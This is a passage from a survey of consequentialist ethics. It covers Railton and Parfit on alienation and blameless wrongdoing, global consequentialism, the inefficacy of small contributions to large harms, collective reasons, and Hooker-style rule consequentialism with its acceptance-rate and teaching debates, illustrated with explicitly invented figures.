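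Railton compared this with a tennis player so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. A coach advises him to attend to the game itself. He does, and comes to love it. He would have dropped the new approach if his results had got worse, but his love of the game is real.

In Railton's example, Juan and Linda live apart and usually meet every other week. One week Linda seems depressed, so Juan makes an extra journey to see her. He knows he could do more good by staying at home and sending the fare to Oxfam, which would dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton concluded that Juan therefore acts wrongly. But if Juan were disposed to send the money instead, he would be less devoted to Linda, and might become cynical and self-centred and do less good over his life. So he should have a character that sometimes leads him knowingly to do wrong.

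Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, objected that Railton had misidentified the source of the problem. The conditions under which a person would end a relationship help determine what sort of relationship it is. Someone who is friendly to a colleague but would drop her if she lost her influence isn't much of a friend, even if he never thinks about her influence. Juan's affection is also conditional, and Linda might mind the condition as much as Anne minds John's reasons.

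Railton answered that all commitments are conditional, and that critics must show that this particular condition would destroy the relationship. Many people would leave a partner who turned out to be cruel, and this doesn't make their love worse. The comparison isn't exact, because cruelty is a fact about the partner, whereas Juan's condition could fail because of strangers' needs. But the condition concerns his way of life as a whole, so Linda need not fear that he will leave her whenever someone else needs him more.

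*The Alienation Objection*, an article in the online textbook that Chappell co-wrote, describes another reply. A utilitarian can be motivated partly by direct concern for particular people, since caring about everyone's well-being means caring about each person. John's mistake would then be to value Anne as a means to some abstract total of well-being. Direct concern would make him less cold, but if he cared equally about everyone, he would still send the fare to the village.

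In 2026, act consequentialists still faced the charge that they are untrustworthy. Linda has more reason to trust Juan than Hodgson's critics of the 1970s could offer, because he acts on his devotion to her even when he knows that this will do less good. She has to accept, though, that he thinks some of his kindness to her is wrong. Pettit, in *Direct Consequentialism Unlimited*, defends a theory that counts more than the consequences that depend on a person's actual situation. This could help explain why reliability matters, because part of what a friend gives is the assurance of help in situations that may never arise.

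### Clare's blameless wrongdoing

In *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagines Clare, a consequentialist who can save either her own child or several strangers. She saves her child. She thinks this is wrong, because it makes the outcome much worse, but she also thinks it would be wrong to rid herself of the love that made her do it. If everyone were a "pure do-gooder", with no attachments strong enough to compete with the desire to do the most good, people would lose much of what makes them happy.

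Suppose, with invented figures, that Clare's love brings 100 units of good over the years, saving her child brings 10, and saving the strangers brings 30.

| Clare's motives | Whom she saves | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Pure do-gooder | Strangers | 30 |
| Loves her child | Her child | 110 |
| Loves her child | Strangers | 130 |

Love is by far the better motive. By the time of the emergency, however, its benefits no longer depend on Clare's choice, and saving the strangers would do 20 units more good. Clare calls her act blameless wrongdoing. It is wrong, but she neither deserves blame nor ought to feel remorse, because it came from a motive that she should keep.

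One objection is that a moral theory cannot demand the impossible, and Clare cannot always avoid wrongdoing. She will sometimes act wrongly if she keeps her love, but getting rid of it would itself be wrong. Clare answers that she can always avoid doing anything that deserves blame, and that this is the most plausible part of the principle that "ought implies can".

Another objection is that a theory shouldn't imply that people ought to make themselves act wrongly. Parfit imagined an enemy who threatens to kill his children unless he lets himself be filmed in an obscene act. The enemy will later threaten to wreck his career with the film, and Parfit will help him commit minor crimes to save it. Almost everyone would agree that Parfit should allow the filming, and that he will act wrongly when he helps with the crimes, because he should let his career be wrecked. So it can be right to acquire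 a disposition and wrong to act on it.

The example refutes the general claim that acts are right because they come from good dispositions, but it doesn't show that Clare acted wrongly. Parfit recognised that people who are not consequentialists will probably think she did nothing wrong. They can agree with her that she deserves no blame, and may wonder what calling her act "wrong" adds.

Parfit considered whether people should change their beliefs as well as their motives. He imagined a case in which the best results would come if everyone, perhaps through hypnosis, forgot consequentialism and came to believe an improved version of ordinary morality. If circumstances later changed so that those beliefs made a nuclear war more likely, nobody would see this as a reason to revise them. Parfit therefore thought that a few people should go on believing consequentialism and keep proof of what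 had happened. The condition on Juan's devotion is a similar safeguard, because without it he would have no reason to reconsider if the devotion began to do serious harm.

### Testing everything by its consequences

Adams and Parfit each applied the test of utility to more than one thing. Global consequentialism generalises this, and tests acts, rules, motives and blame each by its own consequences. Ord (2008), in *How to be a consequentialist about everything*, extended the test to everything else as well. Clare's case then has several verdicts:

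| What is judged | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Saving her child | Wrong, because saving the strangers would have done more good |
| Loving her child | Right, because no other motive open to her would do as much good |
| Blaming her | Wrong, if blame would weaken parents' love and do no good in return |
| A public rule against favouring one's own child | Wrong, if teaching it would do more harm than good |

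Rule utilitarians judge an act by the best rule, but global consequentialists judge it directly by its consequences, so following a good rule does not make a worse act right. Sidgwick had already argued that whether to praise something depends on the effects of praising it.

Supporters of global consequentialism, which judges motives as well as acts by their consequences, say that it explains mixed reactions. In *Is Global Consequentialism More Expressive Than Act Consequentialism?*, Thornley discusses a doctor, Sarah, who secretly kills a healthy person and uses the organs to save five patients. If the details are right, act consequentialism implies that she acted rightly, but few people could approve of her wholeheartedly. Global consequentialists can add that her motives are wrong, because ruthlessness does harm in most situations. Julia Driver and Hilary Greaves, among others, have made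 this point.

Thornley argues that act consequentialists can explain the reaction too. Sarah's act is evidence of a ruthless character, and so of wrong acts on other occasions. Act consequentialists can also tell someone who asks what motives to have that she ought to develop compassionate ones. Global consequentialists would say that she ought to have them, but she can follow that advice only by developing them. Thornley's reply works less well for Martha, who has never acted wrongly and has failed at every attempt to change. Act consequentialists still have no grounds for criticising her, and whether that is a gap in their theory depends on whether a moral theory should assess lives as well as guide choices.

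### Whether the verdicts conflict

Clare ought to love her child and ought to save the strangers, but if she loves her child as she ought to, she will not save them. Roger Crisp treated such results as a paradox in the 1990s. In *Can Consequentialism Cover Everything?*, Streumer (2003) concluded that consequentialism can cover only things that belong to a combination agents can bring about. If Clare cannot both love her child and save the strangers, her best combination is the one worth 110 units, which includes saving her child.

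Brown (2005), in *Blameless Wrongdoing and Agglomeration*, replied that the argument relies on an unstated premise called agglomeration, the principle that if a person ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both. Someone who has carelessly promised to attend two weddings at the same hour may seem to be a counterexample, since he ought to go to each but can't go to both. Rejecting the premise removes the contradiction but doesn't settle which wedding he should attend.

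How serious the conflict is also depends on what Clare can do. On Smart's definition, an available act is anything she would do if she chose to, and Parfit allowed that she could save the strangers by an effort of will. So she can satisfy both demands on this occasion and reach the total of 130. But she can't act like a pure do-gooder every time and keep her love, so over a lifetime the theory requires a series of acts and a motive that she can't combine.

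Streumer also claimed that consequentialists see no significant difference between doing an act and bringing it about that someone does it. The blog post *Acts and Meta-Acts* (2009) answers that bringing an act about can have further consequences of its own. By becoming a loving mother, Clare makes it likely that she will one day save the wrong people, but she also gives her child years of love.

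Lang (2004), in *A Dilemma for Objective Act-Utilitarianism*, raised a related objection to theories like Railton's, on which the rightness of an act depends on its results but people may decide what to do in other ways. Lang argued that such a theory either makes inconsistent claims about which acts are right or becomes the view that people should try to maximise utility directly. In Juan's case, if approving of his character means approving of the acts it leads to, his journey is both right and wrong. If it doesn't, and he treats the verdict on the journey as an instruction, he should override his devotion and stay at home. Railton avoided the inconsistency by approving of the character and condemning the journey. He must then deny that Juan should always try to follow the verdict, which leaves him open to Williams's complaint that the standard plays too small a role.

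In *Global consequentialism*, Greaves (2020) defends the theory against the charge of inconsistency but doubts that it improves on simply saying which things are better than others. Clare's love is better than any other motive she could have had, and saving the strangers would have been better than saving her child. These statements are consistent, and the conflict appears only when they are restated as claims about what Clare ought to do or be.

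The word "right" may also mean something different when people apply it to character. In *The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, McElwee argues that consequentialism is plausible as a theory of what there is reason to do, but that other moral judgements concern what there is reason to feel. Adams had given an example of the difference. An industrialist's greed may sometimes predictably do more good than a kinder motive would. It can then be useful to leave him as he is, and even to praise him, but that does not make his greed more admirable.

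## Small contributions to large harms, 1984–2026

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit described Clare, whose choice makes a great difference to the people she might save. He also described torturers who each seem to make no difference. At first, a thousand torturers had one victim each. Each victim started the day in mild pain, and the torturer turned a switch a thousand times. No single turn made the pain noticeably worse, but together the turns left the victim in severe pain. Now each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

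Act utilitarianism judges each of these "harmless torturers" by what would have happened if he had acted differently. If every victim would have felt the same, he seems to have done nothing wrong. The same reasoning seems to excuse a factory owner whose smoke spreads so thinly that nobody breathes more than one molecule of it, and a villager who takes one extra fish from a lake that would be emptied if everyone did the same.

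Kagan (2011) explains in *Do I Make a Difference?* why such cases should trouble even a convinced consequentialist. A consequentialist can accept the unwelcome verdict that framing an innocent man is right when it would do the most good. But people object to the torturers and the polluters because of the bad results, and consequentialism is supposed to judge acts by their results. Harrod's test, which asks what would happen if everyone did the same, condemns all these acts, but using it means no longer judging each act by its own effects.

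### What a group does together

Parfit proposed a smaller change. He thought an act that harms nobody can still be wrong if it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither gunman made a difference to whether he died, but together they killed him. To exclude passers-by, Parfit counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

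Dividing the total among the people who took part is simpler but gives bad advice. Kagan describes five people who save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough. If each gets credit for five lives, the fifth person seems to do better by joining the other four, which saves no additional lives, than by saving somebody else who will otherwise die.

Kagan also had doubts about group duties. A torturer is not the group, so it is unclear whether he inherits its duty to stop. It is also unclear what he should do if the group's duty conflicts with his own. Suppose the other 999 torturers will keep pressing their buttons whatever he does, and the guards will let him out to treat a sick child only if he presses his. The group ought to stop, but he will do more good by pressing.

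### A small chance of a large effect

Most act utilitarians have argued that such acts do make a difference, though rarely. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, applied this reasoning to voting. On one estimate, a single vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. If the better candidate's victory would be worth an average of 10 units (an invented figure) to each of 230 million Americans, the expected value of a vote is 23 units, less the trouble of casting it. Ignoring such tiny chances, as some writers had advised act utilitarians to do, would mean ignoring almost the whole reason for voting.

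Peter Singer made a similar argument about chickens in 1980. He held that a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 100,000 birds a year from factory farming is as good as the certainty of sparing ten. Alastair Norcross, another utilitarian, gave a version with different figures in 2004, and Kagan worked through the argument in most detail. In his version, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have sold. A shopper therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25, so the expected effect of her purchase is one chicken. If the chicken's suffering on a factory farm outweighs what she gains by eating it, she should not buy it. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because a larger crate makes the chance smaller in the same proportion.

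Kagan points out that a customer makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, whatever their place in the queue. Suppose the butcher orders one crate for every 25 chickens he sells. If he sells 67 in a day, he orders two crates, and he would still have ordered two if any one customer had stayed at home. Nobody made a difference, including the 25th and 50th customers. If he sells 75, every customer made a difference, since without any one of them he would have sold 74 and ordered one crate fewer. A shopper who knows nothing about the total should therefore put the chance of making a difference at 1 in 25.

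By this argument, the purchase is wrong only on the expected-value form of act utilitarianism. On the actual-consequence form, most purchases are not wrong, because they turn out to be harmless. Kagan also accepts that a shopper may buy the 67th chicken if she somehow knows that the other customers will buy exactly 66.

### Stocks, waste and tipping points

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that real shoppers often know enough to be nearly sure that they are far from a tipping point. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells the leftovers to a neighbour as fuel. Richard would print 25,000 if he ever sold more than 18,000, but for years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000. On Kagan's reasoning, a customer has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more shirts. For anyone who knows Richard's sales, the chance is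 far smaller and the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero.

Budolfson thinks the meat trade is similar. Shops and wholesalers always have some meat that goes out of date and ends up as dog food, and this slack can absorb one person's purchase before it affects a farm. The slack can be small as long as it is reliable. He adds that farmers may respond weakly to the changes that do reach them. For instance, American ranchers who lease government land tend to raise as many cattle as their permits allow, regardless of small changes in price.

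The table shows how much the result depends on the size of the chance. It assumes an order is for 25 chickens, each chicken's suffering counts as a loss of 100 units, and the shopper gains 1 unit by eating chicken rather than something else. All the figures are invented.

| Chance of triggering an order | Expected extra chickens | Expected harm | Act utilitarian verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 25 | 1 | 100 | Don't buy |
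| 1 in 250 | 0.1 | 10 | Don't buy |
| 1 in 2,500 | 0.01 | 1 | Either |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | Buy |

If Budolfson is right that the chance is nearly infinitesimal, shoppers belong in the bottom row or below it. Norcross replied in 2020 that such objections do not undermine his calculations or Kagan's, and that even significantly different calculations could support the same conduct. In the second row, for example, the purchase is still wrong even though its expected effect is only a tenth of a chicken.

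Waste does not settle the matter by itself. A butcher who throws away ten chickens every week still has to order more when his sales rise, so regular waste can move the tipping point without making it any harder to reach. The dispute turns on facts about the trade:

- how much a shop's sales vary unpredictably, compared with the size of an order;
- whether shops and wholesalers cut their orders when sales fall, or let the waste grow;
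- how many fewer animals farmers raise when orders fall slightly.

If a shop's sales vary by hundreds from week to week, nobody can tell whether the total will be close to a multiple of 25, so Kagan's 1 in 25 chance that a single purchase changes the shop's order is about right for that stage of the supply chain. If farmers then cut production by only half of any fall in orders, buying one fewer chicken reduces expected production by half a chicken.

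Arithmetic also limits how small the effects can be. In the dissertation that Piper criticised, Gibbard pointed out that the combined effect of many acts is the sum of the effects of adding each in turn. If a fall in sales from a million chickens to none would reduce production by a million, the effects must average one chicken per purchase. Most shoppers can have an effect of 0.0025 only if others have a much larger one. This is plausible for Richard, whose sales have stayed in the same flat stretch for years, but less plausible for an industry that has to follow demand up and down over decades.

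Budolfson also raises an objection that doesn't depend on how the meat trade works now. Suppose farmers deliberately raised far more animals than they could sell, so that no customer could affect the number. Act utilitarianism would then permit people to buy the meat, even though the farmers had only made things worse. An act utilitarian can accept that one person's boycott would be pointless in that case, and work to change the law instead.

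### Harms without a trigger

All this assumes that there is a tipping point somewhere. The philosopher Julia Nefsky has argued since 2011 that some harms have none. *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh 2023) sets out her version of another of Parfit's cases, in which 10,000 men in a desert are in pain from thirst. Each of 10,000 people nearby can pour a pint of water into a cart, which will share the water equally among the men. One pint gives each man a ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop. Nefsky thinks that a drop cannot take anyone from one level of thirst to another, because the boundaries between levels are too vague.

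Kagan had tried to prove that such cases are impossible. Suppose one victim is wired to a machine with a thousand switches. With all of them off, he says he is not in pain. If turning on one more switch never changed how he felt, he would have to give the same answer with one switch on, with two, and so on up to a thousand. But with all thousand on he is in agony and says so, so at least one switch must change how he feels. The change may be slight. Kagan suggests that it might show only in his reporting mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred rather than ten.

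The argument resembles the Sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, yet eventually no heap is left. Nefsky replies that philosophers have not solved this paradox, so Kagan cannot use it to show that her description of the case is impossible. But an act utilitarian needs only well-being to change somewhere along the way, not a precise point at which mild thirst becomes severe. If no step changed well-being, it is hard to see how the man at the end could be worse off than the man at the beginning.

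*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2013) argues that either many of the contributions each make a very small difference or a few of them trigger large ones. The expected value is much the same either way. If a thousand turns of the switch cause 1,000 units of pain, each turn causes 1 unit on average. A torturer in the bad old days therefore did 1,000 units of harm to one victim, while a harmless torturer can expect to do 1 unit to each of a thousand victims, the same total.

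Nefsky is also sceptical about this use of expected value. Her 2019 survey, which Philosophy, et cetera's *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) discusses, separates cases where an act has an extremely small chance of making a difference, such as voting, from cases where it can make only a tiny difference. A tiny difference may seem too weak a reason to give up anything, and Kagan's arithmetic partly answers this worry. If each person's gain really is larger than the average harm, the acts together do more good than harm, and an act utilitarian has no bad result to explain. Other philosophers accept that there may be nothing for any individual to do. *What Is the Point of Helping?*, a paper on Parfit's water case, argues that this is hard to believe, since the thirsty men will go on suffering if nobody pours.

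### When someone else would do it anyway

Venkatesh argues that expected value cannot help in another kind of case, where an act has a large effect but somebody else would have done the same. George's job in the weapons laboratory is an example, if his rival would do equivalent research. The appointment greatly affects the development of the weapons, but somebody is certain to take the job, so George's taking it makes no expected difference.

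Markets produce many cases in which someone else causes the harm that one person avoids. Under a cap-and-trade scheme, which limits emissions by selling a fixed number of permits, a family that gives up flying may simply free permits for someone else to use. A clothing company that pays its suppliers more may lose business to a harsher rival. Such replacement is seldom complete, because not all emissions need permits and some fossil fuel may stay in the ground, but it makes small effects smaller still. The economist and philosopher John Broome estimated that a drive in an SUV does about $1 of expected harm, and Venkatesh thinks the true figure is lower once replacement is counted.

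*When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2020) argues that act utilitarianism gives the sensible verdict when other people are determined to do the harm whatever happens, because the fault lies with them and one person's refusal helps nobody. On this view, a theory is open to criticism only if people who successfully follow it produce the harm together.

Suppose George and his rival are both act utilitarians, and each expects the other to accept the job. Whichever gets it has done nothing wrong, since the research would have gone ahead without him. If both had refused, each would also have acted rightly, and there would have been no research. Like Whiff and Poof with their buttons, they can both satisfy act utilitarianism and still get the worse result.

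### Reasons from patterns of action

Woodard (2019), in *Taking Utilitarianism Seriously*, tries to explain why George might refuse even if refusing would change nothing. Woodard thinks people have two kinds of reason. An act-based reason comes from the good an act itself would do, and is the only kind that act utilitarianism recognises. A pattern-based reason comes from the goodness of a larger pattern that includes the act.

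In Woodard's example, a shopper is about to buy the last gadget in stock when she remembers that children made it in dangerous conditions. If she leaves it, the next person in the queue will buy it, so leaving it does no good. She may still think, "I want no part in that." Couples who stop at two children for the sake of the environment may be reasoning in the same way. If they cared only about their own effect, one child would be better than two. Two matters because the population would stay roughly stable if everyone had about that many.

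Woodard once held that people could have reasons to play their part in a good pattern of action even if others were certain not to play theirs. He changed his mind because of an argument by Alexander Dietz. Suppose that war and disease will end for ever if Wendy and Hans both press a button. If only one of them presses, an innocent person will die and nothing else will change. Wendy is willing to press, but Hans is not. If the pattern in which both press gave Wendy a reason in proportion to its enormous value, she ought to press, even though this would kill someone and achieve nothing. Woodard now holds that a pattern gives someone a reason to play their part only if there is some chance that the others will play theirs. On this view, if there is no chance that Hans will press, Wendy should consider only what her own act will do.

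This restriction makes the theory safer but brings back the collapse problem. If breaking a promise would do more good than keeping it, then "everyone else keeps their promises and I break mine" is also a pattern, and a better one than universal promise-keeping. A person would then never have a pattern-based reason to keep a promise that it would be better to break. To avoid this, Woodard suggests that perhaps only established practices count, such as promising or respecting rights. Breaking one's word while others keep theirs is not a practice. The suggestion would also give Jim a reason not to shoot the villager, even though Pedro will not cooperate, because many other people respect the right to life. But Woodard admits that the suggestion is too narrow, since it leaves out people who want to start a new practice. He also admits that he has not explained why practices should have special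 standing. An act utilitarian will suspect that the limit to established practices is there only to produce the right answers.

### The altruist's dilemma

Hayward gives a political example of the problem. Henry, a new graduate who wants to do as much good as he can, asks an organisation called Doing the Best We Can for advice. It tells him that political reform would be extremely valuable but needs many people, so he would do better to earn money and give it to charity. Henry then realises that many of his able and idealistic friends have had the same advice. Reform is unlikely largely because people like them have all concluded that it is unlikely.

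Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 100 such graduates, that reform would do 10,000 units of good but needs all of them, and that a career of giving does 50 units. If they all work for reform, they produce 10,000 units, and if they all give to charity, they produce 5,000. An act utilitarian should choose reform only if there is at least a 0.5% chance that all 99 others will. If their choices are independent, each of them must be about 95% likely to join. If Henry has no idea what they will do and treats each as 50% likely to join, he should give to charity, and so should everyone else.

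The organisation cannot solve this by hiding the act utilitarian reasoning, as Sidgwick might have advised. Henry and his friends are rational and well-meaning, so they would follow its advice only if they could see for themselves that it was right. Hayward concludes that their team reasons, unlike their individual ones, favour working for reform.

But acting on team reasons is a mistake if no one else does. If Henry works for reform and the others don't, he loses the 50 units he could have given and achieves nothing. Hayward therefore says that Henry should give to charity when he can be quite sure the others will not cooperate. When several rational altruists are all trying to predict one another, the two kinds of reason can conflict, and Hayward thinks there is often no single fact about which option is best. That gives Henry little help in choosing a career. Hayward proposes changing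 the situation in advance, by encouraging virtues such as solidarity and passing laws that make cooperation normal. Once Henry can expect others to cooperate, he has both kinds of reason to join them.

In a paper in Campbell and Torpman's *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change* (2024), Krister Bykvist and Karsten Klint Jensen question how much a willingness to cooperate can achieve. In one of their cases, two neighbouring countries face a rising sea. It would be best if both built walls, and second best if both moved their people inland. If only one builds, its wall is useless because the water comes round the side. A theory that required each country to build regardless of what the other did could lead to a catastrophe. Requiring each to be willing to cooperate is safer, but willingness alone doesn't help a country whose neighbour is unwilling and beyond its influence.

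Bykvist and Jensen also count the losses involved in cooperating, which Regan had treated as a minor defect of his theory. Suppose that two walls are worth 10 units, moving inland is worth 6, and each country loses 1 unit in reaching an understanding. They end up with 8, which is more than 6 but less than the 10 they would have had if both had simply built. If each lost more than 2 units, they would have done better to move their people inland without consulting each other. The loss would matter less if people learned the habit of cooperating once and used it in many such choices, as Hayward recommends.

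## Rule consequentialism rebuilt as a code to be taught, 2000–2026

The habit of cooperating that Hayward wants people to learn has to be taught, and teaching takes time and effort. Early rule utilitarians, including John Austin and, in 1959, Richard Brandt, left this burden out and compared sets of rules by the good that people would do by obeying them. In the 1960s Brandt began to count the burden of teaching a moral code too, and Brad Hooker made it part of the best-known modern version of rule consequentialism in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000).

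According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers from the mid-1960s to the mid-1990s thought rule consequentialism faced a fatal dilemma, because it either collapsed into act consequentialism, as Lyons had argued, or became incoherent by forbidding acts that would do the most good. Smart's charge of rule worship also counted against it.

### From obeying rules to accepting them

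A rule can do good or harm apart from the acts it leads to. People who know that their neighbours accept a rule against theft worry less about their property. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, gives the example of a harmful rule that forbids parents to take any special interest in their own children. Many parents would find the rule distressing before they had done anything to comply with it, and some could comply only by stifling their affection.

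Hooker asks what would happen if people internalised a code, which involves more than obeying it. Someone who has internalised a rule is disposed to keep it, feels guilty when she breaks it, resents other people's breaches and believes these reactions are justified. She may still break the rule through error or temptation.

On Hooker's theory, an act is wrong if the ideal code forbids it. The ideal code is the set of rules that would have the highest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation worldwide internalised it. The calculation includes the burden of getting them to do so. Value means well-being, with some extra weight for the worst-off people, which makes the theory rule consequentialist rather than strictly rule utilitarian. If two codes tie, Hooker prefers the one closer to conventional morality, because a larger change is more likely to have unforeseen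 effects, and most of these seem to be bad.

### What it costs to teach a code

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of how the burden of teaching can decide between two codes. Code A is fairly simple and undemanding. Code B is more complicated and demanding, but would do 5 units more good once people had accepted it.

| | Value once accepted | Cost of teaching | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
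| Code A | n | 1 | n − 1 |
| Code B | n + 5 | 7 | n − 2 |

Code A is the better one to teach, even though Code B is better for a society that already has it. Teaching B takes effort from the pupils as well as the teachers. Children begin by caring mostly about themselves and a few other people, so a code that required large and repeated sacrifices for strangers would be very hard to teach them. Hooker thinks the ideal code would require significant sacrifices over a whole life, but no more than that.

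Hooker counts only the burden of teaching children who have no moral code yet. If the calculation also included the burden of changing adults' minds, a non-racist code would have counted as far more burdensome to introduce in Mississippi in the 1960s than in Michigan, and people's existing racism would be a reason to leave them with a worse code. Leonard Kahn and others have argued that a rule consequentialist should accept some variation between societies anyway.

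If the calculation starts with the children, it is unclear which code their teachers hold. If the teachers have already internalised the ideal code, someone must have taught it to them, and the calculation ignores that burden. If they haven't, they must teach rules that conflict with their own, which is also a burden. The first generation is therefore partly fictional. This matters little if the teachers serve only to make the comparison between codes fair, but it weakens the claim that the theory uses realistic assumptions about moral education.

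### Where the exceptions stop

Lyons's argument that a rule utilitarian must keep adding exceptions works if all that matters is what people would achieve by complying perfectly. But if teaching the rules also matters, every exception has drawbacks. Children must learn it, adults will be tempted to think it applies when it merely suits them, and other people, knowing this, will rely on the rule a little less.

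Consider three exceptions that a society might add to the rule "keep your promises". The figures are invented.

| Exception | Good done by using it correctly | Cost of learning, misuse and lost trust | Add it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To prevent a disaster | 50 | 4 | Yes |
| When the other person obtained the promise by fraud | 10 | 2 | Yes |
| When the gain is at least 10 and the chance of discovery is below 20% | 3 | 8 | No |

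The last exception would let Anna break her promise to Ben. Act utilitarianism permits the breach because it does more good, while the ideal code forbids it because teaching everyone the exception would do more harm than good. Because the two theories disagree about this case, the collapse argument fails against this version of rule consequentialism.

The reply relies on facts about human beings. If children could learn a code of any length without effort and applied it without bias, Code B would beat Code A and the list of exceptions would grow. Harsanyi's point would still limit the list, because even if nobody misuses the exception, people make fewer bargains when they know that others may break their word for small gains.

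Some critics object that these are the wrong facts. Most people think it would be wrong to kill an innocent person for a small overall gain, even if children found such exceptions easy to learn. A rule consequentialist can answer that the fear caused by such a rule would still count against it, but then the prohibition depends on how frightened people would be.

### How many people accept the code

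Hooker takes "the overwhelming majority" to mean about 90%. If everyone accepted and obeyed the rules against assault and theft, and knew that everyone else did, there would be little use for rules about punishment, and the ideal code would leave them out because every rule takes effort to teach. A real society needs rules about punishment, so Hooker assumes that some people will reject the code. He stays close to 100% because he thinks that moral rules are, ideally, for everyone to accept.

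The philosopher Michael Ridge objected in 2006 that setting the level of acceptance at 90% rather than 89% or 91% is arbitrary, and that something as important as morality should not depend on an arbitrary choice. He proposed averaging each code's expected value over every level of acceptance from 0% to 100%.

Holly Smith, in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules* (2010), agreed that the 90% acceptance level was arbitrary but saw no point in averaging over levels that a society would never aim for. The generation that teaches a code can influence how many people accept it, for instance by teaching more harshly, so it should look for the code that would do the most good at that code's best level of acceptance. Pushing acceptance higher can do more harm than good, since the last few people are the hardest to persuade.

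In *Rule Consequentialism and the Problem of Partial Acceptance* (2013), Kevin Tobia replied that the level of acceptance at which a code does best may be very unlikely to occur. He weighted the code's value at each level by the probability of that level. The four tests can favour four different codes, as in an invented example where only four levels of acceptance are possible, with probabilities of 20%, 60%, 20% and 0%.

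| | 50% accept it | 70% accept it | 90% accept it | 100% accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | 0 | 10 | **50** | 20 |
| Code 2 | **80** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Code 3 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Code 4 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

Hooker's test selects Code 1, which does best at 90% acceptance. Smith's selects Code 2, the only code to reach 80 at any level. Ridge's selects Code 3, which has the highest average, 40, and Tobia's selects Code 4, which has the highest probability-weighted value, 34. Code 3 also does best under universal acceptance, the standard Teemu Toppinen defended in 2016.

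Another weakness of Ridge's average, which Hooker and Guy Fletcher pointed out, is that one extreme value can distort it. Suppose a code is worth 10 at each whole percentage of acceptance from 0 to 100, and a rival is worth 1,100 if everyone accepts it but 0 at every lower level. The rival's average is about 10.9, so Ridge has to prefer it, although nobody expects universal acceptance.

Tobia's test is the most natural one for a theory that already uses expected value, but it makes the ideal code depend on forecasts that nobody can make with much confidence. The 90% figure is simple, and its arbitrariness matters only if a different code would do better at 85% or 95%.

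Smith also pointed out that the results of 90% acceptance depend on what the other 10% believe. If they accept a code much like the majority's, there will be few conflicts and little need for enforcement, but if they accept codes that clash violently with it, the results will be very different. Any version that fixes a rate therefore has to specify what everyone else believes.

### From accepting a code to teaching it

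Other rule consequentialists have avoided choosing an acceptance rate by comparing what would happen if a society taught each code to everyone, including pupils who would misunderstand it, reject it or lack the motivation to keep it. They predict the level of acceptance instead of assuming it. Tim Mulgan, a former critic of rule consequentialism, developed a version in 2006. Dale Miller's *Moral Education and Rule Consequentialism* (2021) defends another, with an exception for people whose cognitive or motivational impairments prevent them from learning a code.

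| Version | An act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best results if… | What the version adds |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying (Austin, Brandt in 1959) | people complied with them | |
| Accepting (Hooker in 2000) | about 90% of each new generation internalised them | Trust, distress, other effects of people's attitudes, and learning costs |
| Teaching (Dale Miller in 2021) | society taught them to everyone | A forecast of how many people would accept them |

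Timothy Miller came to a similar view from the debate about acceptance rates. In *Solving Rule-Consequentialism's Acceptance Rate Problem* (2015), he suggested comparing codes together with methods of teaching and enforcing them, and calculating how many people would accept each code as a result. In *Rule-Consequentialism's Assumptions* (2018), Tobia objected that this only moves the problem. The same lessons may persuade 70% of people or 90%, so a theorist still has to decide whether to consider the best result, the average or the probability-weighted average. Theorists also can't simply stipulate the method, since politics and custom affect how parents and schools teach.

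In *From Compliance, to Acceptance, to Teaching* (2020), Timothy Miller argued that the usual case for acceptance wrongly assumes that compliance is the only alternative, and that the supposed advantages of acceptance really favour teaching. In *Acceptance Based or Teaching Based Rule Consequentialism* (2024), Sauchelli concluded that teaching versions do no better than acceptance versions when judged by what a rule consequentialist theory should ideally achieve.

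Tobia's objection is less damaging if the theory uses expected value throughout, because an uncertain result can then be weighed like any other uncertainty about a code. However, the teaching version makes the wrongness of an act depend on a forecast of how a whole society would respond to lessons it may never receive.

### Three factories on a river

Smith's most serious objection concerns rules that tell a person what to do in the light of what others are doing. Rule consequentialists need such rules so that nobody has to make pointless sacrifices. In her example, three factories stand beside a river, which stays healthy as long as no more than one of them discharges its waste. Burning the waste costs more. The best rules seem to be:

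- if both of the others are discharging, discharge too, because the river is already ruined;
- if exactly one of the others is discharging, burn;
- if neither of the others is discharging, discharge, because the river can take it.

If all three owners accept and follow these rules, either all three discharge, each correctly pointing to the other two, and ruin the river, or one discharges while the others burn, and the river stays healthy. Smith concluded that universal acceptance of this code has no determinate consequences, so nobody can rank the code against its rivals. She thought this defeated every version of rule consequentialism she considered. Yeo disputes the objection in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules*, a reply with the same main title as Smith's paper.

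Like Whiff and Poof, the owners can all follow an amended rule and still get the worse result. One way to rank the codes is to estimate how likely each pattern is. Suppose each owner who burns loses 1 unit and a ruined river is a loss of 90. The conditional rules then lead to a loss of 90 or 2, while the plain rule "always burn" leads to a loss of 3. The conditional rules are better only if the chance that all three owners discharge is below 1 in 88, or about 1.1%. Unless the owners can coordinate very reliably, the ideal code should require them to burn.

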